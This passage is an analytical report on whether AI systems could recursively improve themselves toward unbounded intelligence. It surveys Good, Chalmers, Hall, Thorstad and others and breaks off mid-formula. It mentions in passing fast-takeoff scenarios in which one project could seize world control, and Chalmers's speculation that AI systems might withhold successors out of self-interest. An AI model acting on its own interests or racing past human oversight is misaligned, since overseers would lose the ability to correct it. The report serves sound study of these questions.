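# Whether an AI System Could Raise Its Own Intelligence by Taking Part in Human Society and Redesigning Itself

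## What is being claimed

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps build a better AI system, which is then better at making the next improvement. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the late 1950s. Some expect capability to rise faster and faster, at least for a time, and call this an intelligence explosion. Some go further and claim that a capable enough system could keep raising its intelligence without limit by living and working among people, learning from them and improving its own design.

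In this report, "intelligence" means an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts this definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It covers both people and machines and does not mention consciousness, but it does not solve the problem of measurement. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections the review summarises, points out that growth which looks exponential on one scale can look like a straight line on another. Whether intelligence is growing "ever faster" therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

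### Good's argument and Kurzweil's claim

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. The most quoted version dates from 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

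Good's short argument leaves a lot open. His definition starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, so the argument doesn't explain how to build the first one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The premises don't specify how much better each system is than the last, or how long each takes to build. Good also concluded that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", which is a much weaker claim than that their intelligence would become infinite.

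The word "limit" comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would "augment their own capacities without limit". He was contrasting them with human brains, which are confined to skulls that have room for about a hundred trillion connections between neurons and that evolution enlarges very slowly. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he writes more carefully that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and that the acceleration will continue until intelligence comes close to saturating the matter and energy nearby, after which it will have to spread outward through the universe. He expected the intelligence of civilisation to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of this century, which is an enormous but finite increase. Machines could escape the limits of the brain and still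 face other limits.

Drew McDermott was a prominent critic of Kurzweil's case. Ben Goertzel defended it in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), but also proposed a different route to human-level AI, through systems that act in virtual worlds.

### Two ways to gain

Learning through participation means gaining ability by dealing with people, institutions and other AI systems. For example, a system that answers bank customers' questions might learn from their complaints which answers were wrong. It gets better at the job, but its design doesn't change. Self-redesign means that a system changes its own code, internals, training method or hardware, or designs a successor. For example, a system might rewrite the software used to train the next model so that the same chips accomplish more.

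Kurzweil expected machines to master the knowledge of the whole civilisation through the internet and pass skills to one another at high speed, and also to rewrite their own source code.

People take part in society a great deal but do almost nothing to redesign themselves. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose account Everitt and colleagues describe, uses the example of a child at school, who improves her knowledge and her methods of thinking but runs them on a brain that evolution supplied. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar point in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. Each human generation adds to the knowledge that the next one starts from, but parents do not design better brains for their children. Human history is therefore much better evidence about participation in society than about self-redesign.

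Participation and redesign can happen in the same job. Suppose an AI developer employs an AI system as an engineer. A colleague gives it a bug to fix, rejects its first attempt and explains why, and the system learns from this participation and handles the next bug better. But the program it repaired is used to train the developer's next model, so the system has also helped design its successor. If the developer then trains the successor on records of the exchange, the colleague's explanation helps shape the new system too.

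### Three separate questions

Disputes about self-improvement often run three questions together:

1. Can the process start? An AI system has to be able to contribute something real to the making of a better one.
2. Does each round pay for the next? The improved system has to find further improvements at least as readily as its predecessor did, although the easy ones have gone.
3. Is there a ceiling, and how far above human ability does it lie?

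The total gain from repeated rounds of self-improvement depends heavily on how much each round adds. Suppose the first round makes a system 10 per cent better at AI research. If every later round also adds 10 per cent, fifty rounds multiply its ability about 117 times. If each round adds only half the percentage of the round before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many rounds follow. Economists use the term "returns to research" for how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. The pace of improvement also depends on how long one full round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Fifty rounds would take half a century at a year each, but less than a year at a week each.

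Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A process can start and then die out, and Ord deliberately counts such cases as recursive self-improvement. It can also accelerate for a long time and then flatten. Ord argues that models with explosive growth may describe the early part of a curve very well even if the curve levels off later, and that level could be many orders of magnitude above the start. Growth without a ceiling need not be explosive, since a system that gained the same amount every year would eventually pass any given level without accelerating.

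So an argument that intelligence cannot rise forever, even a perfect one, leaves open whether machines could rise far above people. The reverse mistake is just as easy. A trend that flattens need not have met a limit on intelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the company that makes the Claude models, lists chip production, electricity and the bandwidth between chips among the things that could stall progress first. (The company considers a stall unlikely.)

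### How developers build a present-day system, and which parts it could change

Most of the current discussion concerns large language models. The core of such a system is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the network has learned.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. A training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar and facts and becomes fairly skilled at reasoning. All of this learning comes from the records of human society, without any interaction with the people who left them.

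The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens the patterns that led to high scores. A verifier is anything that decides whether an answer or a change is an improvement, such as a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes several recent gains, especially in coding and mathematics, to a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In those fields a program can mark answers right or wrong without human help, so the model can practise on a huge scale.

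Engineers put the finished model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold lets the model, which only produces text on its own, open files, run code, read the result and try again. Training and running AI systems takes computing power, called compute.

A system with the necessary skill and permissions could alter any of these parts, at very different prices.

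| Part | How an AI system could change it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Edit the code, the instructions or the stored notes | Very little; a trial may take minutes |
| Training tasks and data | Write practice problems, sample answers and verifiers | A training run has to follow, and a faulty verifier rewards bad work |
| Weights | Launch further training on a copy of itself | Access and compute; the numbers carry no labels, so editing them by hand achieves little |
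| Training method and network design | Invent a variant, code it and try it on a small model | Results on small models can mislead, and a full-size run is slow and expensive |
| Hardware | Help design chips, or the software that drives them | Factories, power supply, construction |

The weights of a present-day model normally stay fixed while people use it. An AI working as an engineer may retain nothing of a useful correction the next day, unless its scaffold saved a note or the developer trained the model on the conversation. Unlike a person learning at work, a current AI system therefore keeps what it learns through participation only if someone or something makes a separate change to the system.

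### The "self" can be a company

"Self-improvement" can mean a program rewriting its own source code, but present practice is closer to people and AI systems building a better model together. Anthropic divides the making of a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). In a typical round, a person picks a goal, AI systems write the code and run the experiments, other AI systems check the code for faults, and people decide which results to trust and what goes into the next model. That model then does some of the work in the following round, so the process improves one of its own parts without any single program rewriting itself.

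According to Everitt and colleagues, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on advanced technology, believes an increasingly automated research process could reach superhuman intelligence without any single agent that plans and pursues goals.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work AI must do, so two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it has begun there. Ord's definition covers everything from people doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Ball uses "weak recursion" for the use of a technology as an input to its own improvement, as when smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron. He uses "strong recursion" for a technology that can plan and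 carry out the development of its successor by itself, and knows of no case in history.

Salvaggio doubts that a closed loop would get very far. Groups of AI agents usually consist of many copies of one trained model, and he compares such a group to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. With no variety coming in, he argues, the output collapses into noise. If he is right, the people in the loop supply ideas that the copies lack, in addition to supervising them.

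The answer matters for catastrophic risk because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct faults. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that existing safeguards may keep an adequate margin even while capability outpaces control, so speed alone does not prove that disaster will follow.

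### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument is good at finding hidden premises. It can make it plausible that a machine better than people at design would design something better still, but it can't establish how large each later improvement would be. Formal results are stronger where they apply, because a proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built. This makes them the natural evidence on whether self-improvement has a limit. But a theorem about a machine with unlimited time and memory may have little bearing on one with limited resources, and a proof that a limit exists doesn't necessarily show that it is near human ability.

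Growth models show which assumptions about returns to research would lead to an explosion, but finding out whether those assumptions are true requires measurement. Ord warns that recent models often track computational efficiency (how much AI labour a given amount of compute provides) because intelligence is so hard to measure. In such a model, the quantity of labour explodes, but the labour need not become any cleverer.

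For animals, human culture and science, we at least have a long record of intelligence and knowledge growing. But nobody can rerun that history with one factor changed, and it is easy to read too much into its trends. For example, Kurzweil charted milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled. According to Everitt and colleagues, Modis himself argued that an S-shaped curve fitted such data better than an exponential, with the fastest change around 1990.

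Experiments are the best evidence on whether the process can start and on its first few rounds, because researchers can change one factor and observe the result. Their weakness is that they test only some of the abilities a self-improving system would need. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks include only problems that fit on a test, typically ones with answers a program can check, and that progress on those problems does not establish progress in the other abilities.

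Only AI companies run the whole loop at full scale, so their records are the best evidence of whether the rounds produce gains in practice. But the companies also control what outsiders may see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced the fullest outside assessment so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

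## Arguments about whether human-level AI could build something smarter

### Good's argument, step by step

Good's case for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of a long paper that is mostly about meaning, memory and groups of neurons. Including the steps that he left unstated, it runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
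2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each of its successors.
7. So machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves human intelligence far behind.

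The argument is sound as far as the third line, which follows from the definition. But it doesn't show that the machine can design something more intelligent than itself, because the machine could surpass every human designer and still have no better design within reach. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful ten-year-old, because careful play on both sides always ends in a draw. Similarly, the best designer in the world might only find the designs that people would have found anyway, but sooner and at lower cost.

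Repeating the step also assumes that the second machine, designed by the first, is better at designing AI than the first. It might not be, because a system could become much better at chemistry or law without getting any better at building AI.

Even if every machine builds a smarter one, shrinking gains can keep intelligence from rising very far. If the second machine exceeds the first by one unit and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never passes 2 units.

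### Chalmers's repair

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that these assumptions are out in the open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument, complained in an article for the think tank IEET that he refused to define these terms. The published paper does define them, though it assumes that a single scale can rank people, mice and machines.) The argument has three premises:

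1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which Chalmers defines narrowly.

He gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

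The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because designers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Developers now use machine learning to build AI, which supports this part of his argument.

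The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument, but Chalmers states the missing assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people score 100 on some measure and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine scores 1.1 times as high as people do, so by the thesis it can build one that scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next machine can reach at least 133, and so on. At 10 per cent a round, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds. The thesis has to hold only for that many rounds and within one family of systems.

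This version of the argument does not require general intelligence. Programming ability could be what amplifies itself, as long as better programmers can build still better programmers. Other abilities would increase with it if they are linked to it closely enough. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

He then sorts the ways in which an explosion could fail to happen:

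- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink. His example of shrinking gains is a 10 per cent increase that leads to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Programming ability might explode without bringing along the ability to solve scientific or social problems.
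- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines might have the ability to build something smarter and never use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, unwillingness, or active prevention by law or force.

Only manifestation obstacles count as defeaters, so the phrase "absent defeaters" covers a war that halts research but not diminishing returns. If returns diminish, the proportionality thesis is false and the argument fails.

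Chalmers thought unwillingness and prevention were the most likely reasons AI systems would not create smarter ones. AI+ systems might be clever enough to see that creating successors is not in their interests. When he raised prevention as a possibility with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States government would not try to stop AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

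Chalmers also separates speed from intelligence. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. To outside observers, the first round takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The total never exceeds four years, so infinitely many rounds fit within that time and intelligence passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called singular growth. The arithmetic is the same as in the case of shrinking gains, but here the time per round shrinks. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he argues that a limited rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

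The repaired argument is valid, so its success depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true of real machines. Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that produce a further gain of more than 10 per cent. He adds that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person enabled Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important.

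The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example covers only one point on the curve, in the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Nobody denies that returns can be high at that stage. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and did not design computers. And it is odd to call the difference in design ability small when its results were so large. These objections leave the thesis unsupported but do not refute it.

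### A chain of minds without a general theory

A similar gap had already come up in an exchange in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* about Kurzweil's claim that machines would augment their own capacities without limit. *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006) disputed the claim. According to a student summary of the exchange (Proulx, 2007), McDermott objected that unlimited improvement was unrealistic and that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was coming. Kurzweil would need to show that a machine can always find a further improvement, rather than just assert it by describing machines as improving "without limit".

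McDermott asked whether there are principles of intelligence that would support limitless insight as Bernoulli's principle supports the design of wings. Bernoulli's principle relates the speed of a moving fluid to its pressure, and engineers can use it to predict how a wing will behave before anyone builds it. Nobody has a comparable principle for minds. If somebody found one, it might well reveal limits too, since engineers also learn from aerodynamics what a wing cannot do. Proulx lists another of McDermott's objections, that scanning a brain into a computer would still leave people without an understanding of human intelligence. Chalmers later conceded a related point when he declined to count brain emulation as extendible.

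Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He dropped the phrase "without limit" but denied that self-improvement needs a universal theory of intelligence. He argued that each mind only needs to know enough to build the next one. The smarter second mind can then work out how to build the third, even if the first could never have understood the design.

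Goertzel's reply is a good answer to the demand for a theory. Developers already train better language models without any general theory of intelligence, by trying changes and keeping those that work. But his reply doesn't show that a next step always exists. A system that improves itself one step at a time could make a lot of progress and still reach a design that no small change improves, even though better designs exist.

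Chalmers thought the problem of the minor summit was unlikely to stop progress near the human level. Designs can vary in so many ways that there are many paths upward, and a designer who spots a promising region some distance away can leap to it instead of climbing. This is plausible for the first stretch above human ability, but it doesn't guarantee progress through every later stretch. If each mind had an independent 95 per cent chance of knowing enough to build the next, a chain of fifty steps would reach its end only about 8 per cent of the time. The odds improve if many minds work on each step, because one of them can succeed where the others are stuck.

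### Hall's threshold

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, went further than Goertzel and asked whether improvement could continue without limit. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) starts from Turing's estimate that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand. As a shortcut, Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. Decades of attempts to build programs that learn in this open-ended way had failed, and some researchers concluded that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit was a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy".

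Hall asks whether there is a threshold of learning ability above which a system can improve itself without limit. He calls this level universality, by analogy with computers. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and even a very simple machine can be universal. Universality in Hall's sense requires more than human-level intelligence. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can build another equal, but the series could go on forever without any gain in intelligence.

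He also distinguishes universality from speed. He calculates that if computers keep getting faster at the historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally priced hardware would run a thousand times faster than a person. It could complete a college course in ten minutes and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. Such a system would be formidable even if it could never improve its own design.

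Hall gives three arguments against universality. One is that no animal has it. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. Human learning also goes through fixed phases, as with language, and then settles into a fairly static adult understanding. Another argument is the record of AI programs. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within a predefined area, while general programs had to have their knowledge programmed in. Even Eurisko, one of the programs that came closest, eventually stopped making progress. This second argument is much weaker now than in 2007, because large language models learn from experience across a very wide range of subjects.

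The remaining argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. Every learner needs one, because infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of observations. A stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what the learner can learn. On this argument, a universal learner would be too slow to be useful.

On the other side, Hall cites the mathematical result that Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, based on algorithmic probability, will find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and he thinks this rules out any theorem that all learners must stop at a fixed level. His argument leaves largely open how much computing this would take, and each better approximation may need far more than the last.

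He also cites evolution as support. An ordinary search program stalls as the structures it builds become more complex, because there are more possible changes to try. If evolution worked the same way, it should have stopped at single-celled life. It didn't, so he concludes that some technique must keep the search manageable, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Evolution does show that a search can keep producing more complex structures, but it took billions of years and happened across a whole planet.

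Humans have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, yet humans live all over the Earth and chimpanzees are endangered. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than those of modern humans, but their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. Hall thinks only a difference in kind, such as a general and unlimited ability to learn, can explain such a large contrast in results. But accumulated culture could explain much of the contrast without a difference in kind.

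Hall was most convinced by an argument about science. Individuals have poor memories, fixed ideas and short lives, but the scientific community appears to have no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole scientific community, and that machine would be universal.

Hall suspected that the average human mind alone falls just short of the threshold for unlimited self-improvement. He estimated that research scientists need an IQ of about 140, although he admitted that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off. So AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before their self-improvement could compound without limit. Hall concluded that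 any takeoff would be slower than people feared.

Some of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff have not held up. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Programming has since become one of the things AI systems do best. The need for a community would also cause little delay if one research-level system existed and its developer had the compute to run thousands of copies, though it is less clear whether those copies would amount to a scientific community.

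### Where the open-endedness of science comes from

Hall's argument assumes that a machine could reproduce whatever keeps science going. That might be something about individual minds, the institutions that connect them, or their use of observation and experiment.

The physicist David Deutsch attributes universality to individual minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If so, a machine could not have a higher kind of mind. It could think faster and remember more, but people could also use technology to extend their own speed and memory. Hall similarly concludes at the end of his paper that machines "will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively", but he attributes universality to the community and only tentatively to each person in it.

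Deutsch's view rules out Chalmers's AI++ if the comparison with a mouse means that people could never follow the machine's thinking. It still allows machines that are far more capable in practice. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it includes achieving them in time, so a system that did a researcher's lifetime of work in a few weeks would count as much more intelligent in any situation with a deadline. Although the view limits what kinds of mind are possible, it makes it easier to believe that self-improvement can start. If people are universal, nothing in principle prevents them, or an AI at their level, from understanding minds well enough to improve them. The view's weakness is that universality in principle is very hard to test. Hall notes that many people stop making progress in mathematics or music, and nobody can say whether more time would have helped them.

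Institutions matter if science depends on people who think differently from one another. Hall's own answer to the problem of inductive bias relies on such differences. He argues that individuals often get stuck because they have the wrong bias, but a community can try many biases until one fits the part of reality under study. His example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Copies of a single trained model share most of their biases, so a thousand of them would search much less widely than a thousand scientists and might all get stuck in the same place. This is close to Salvaggio's worry about the microphone and the loudspeaker. Developers could vary the training to produce real differences, but they would have to do so deliberately.

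Having more researchers may also not make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard economic model of research, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Taken literally, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from its output per unit of compute on those tasks, because increasing that output does not automatically increase the share. This supports Hall's view that the members of the community must themselves reach research level.

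If progress depends mainly on contact with the world, thinking faster helps less. A system that can read a book in a second still has to wait for cells to grow or a telescope to collect light. In AI research the experiments are mostly training runs, so the scarce input is compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this limit in economic terms. If research labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other, then rapid growth in AI labour will add less and less to progress as the researchers run short of compute. The process can continue for longer if smarter researchers need fewer or smaller experiments.

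Scientists have always had good minds, varied minds and ample means of experiment together, so we can't tell from the history of science which matters most. Hall can therefore claim that a machine with all three would probably be as open-ended as science, but his argument does not establish that good minds alone would be enough.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's.

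Thorstad first points out how much growth this requires. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Growth is much faster in a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the first doubling takes seven and a half months, a thousandfold rise takes just under eighteen, and intelligence approaches infinity at eighteen months. Fast growth also has to last. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data but implied an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

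He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and he argues that this is a feature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing but the remaining tenth cannot, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.
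- Physical constraints get in the way. Chips overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence appears to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

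The evidence for the reason about transistors depends heavily on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in compute produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the Elo scale used for chess and Go is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown that the odds of winning are the right measure of intelligence either, so this isn't evidence for the singularity hypothesis. But the finding can't count strongly against the hypothesis until someone settles how to measure intelligence.

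Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's model is stronger. Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence changes as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. To get explosive growth, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with an imagined system that doubles in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he says is broadly in line with Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistor counts, combined with advances in software. Thorstad replies that transistor counts are not intelligence and that the effort was far from constant, since chipmakers kept the doubling going only by doing far more research. This history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

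Progress can speed up even as problems get harder, because the supply of research can grow too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* states that for this to happen, self-improvement has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose one doubling of ability takes twelve months and the next needs twice as much research. If the improved systems supply three times as much research, the next doubling takes eight months, so progress speeds up. If they supply only one and a half times as much, it takes sixteen months, so progress slows down. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy gives a reason to expect the difficulty to rise, but he would also need to show that it rises faster than the supply of research.

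Several replies to critics like Thorstad defend a more modest claim than the one he attacks. *rebooting the singularity*, a paper posted in draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This doesn't require intelligence to grow by orders of magnitude. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but describes as credible the prospect that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

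Thorstad's own arguments are compatible with this. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A bottleneck that limited a speed-up to ten times would still let a decade of work fit into a year. His case is much stronger against Bostrom's argument that a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years would probably let one project gain control of the world before anyone could react. Slower growth would give competitors time to catch up and governments time to respond. As Thorstad says, anyone who expects a catastrophe without explosive growth has to explain how less powerful systems would cause it.

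## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Kurzweil's claim that machines could raise their capacities without limit assumes that intelligence is a quantity, like height or weight, but the usual measures of intelligence don't measure it as one.

An IQ score always describes a person relative to some larger group, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Modern tests fit people's results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 140 has outscored about 996 people in every thousand, but the scale has no true zero and no unit, so she is not 40 per cent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. About one person in 77 billion would score 200, the IQ of Hall's hypothetical AI. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so that score doesn't correspond to any real ranking.

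Benchmarks for AI systems have a different defect. Their scores stop at 100 per cent, so two systems that answer every question correctly get the same score, even if one could have handled much harder questions. Researchers get round this by combining many benchmarks into one index and adding harder tests as systems master the old ones. But then the shape of the curve depends on how they scale the index, so Walsh's warning about scales applies to benchmarks too. Suppose successive models score 50, 75, 90 and about 96 per cent on a test. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 25 to 15 to 6, but the odds of a correct answer triple each time, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1.

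A deeper objection is that no single number can rank two minds if each is better than the other at some things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists take as evidence of a general ability. Machines need not share this pattern. Legg and Hutter note that a program could get a respectable IQ score by using a separate routine for each type of question, yet be nearly useless at anything else.

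A machine that improved at every task would be more intelligent no matter how anyone weighted the tasks. A common factor across tasks can also rise even if the machine remains much better at some tasks than at others. So the lack of a perfect scale makes it hard to say how fast intelligence is growing, but the idea of growth still has meaning.

*Open-Ended Intelligence* (2015), by David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, describes intelligence as a process in which agents and their problems take shape together, rather than as something an individual has. On this view, it makes little sense to score a fixed agent on a fixed list of problems, because both keep changing. This is a good reason to be cautious about long-range forecasts, since the problems that will matter to a much later civilisation may not exist yet. But the view gives no way to measure whether intelligence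 has grown, so it can't support a claim of unlimited growth.

### Open-ended and unbounded

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if it produces a series of things, such as designs or ways of playing a game, that is both novel and learnable to an observer who watches the system and tries to predict what will come later. The series is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there are always later products that are harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. This is different from having no ceiling, which is what people often mean when they call a process "open-ended".

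Television static fails this test because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing more to learn. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels also fails, because although it keeps surprising the observer, the earlier channels don't help to predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but incomprehensible to a mouse and unsurprising to a far more intelligent alien.

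A process is unbounded if it eventually exceeds any given level. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is unbounded, but it isn't open-ended, because anyone can predict what comes next. A quantity can also rise forever and stay bounded, for example when each gain is half the one before.

During training, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, kept finding ways of playing that surprised human experts, and people who studied its games played better against it. Hughes and colleagues therefore count it as open-ended for human observers. But Go has a finite number of positions, so a best way to play exists and AlphaGo cannot improve beyond it. Another DeepMind system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks and the size of its neural network were limited.

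Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it would have to keep making discoveries. This is a much weaker requirement than having no upper limit, because machines or human scientists could make discoveries for a long time while still being far below a limit.

### A scale with a maximum

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would apply to any agent, human or machine, without ranking it against a group. They turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

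Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

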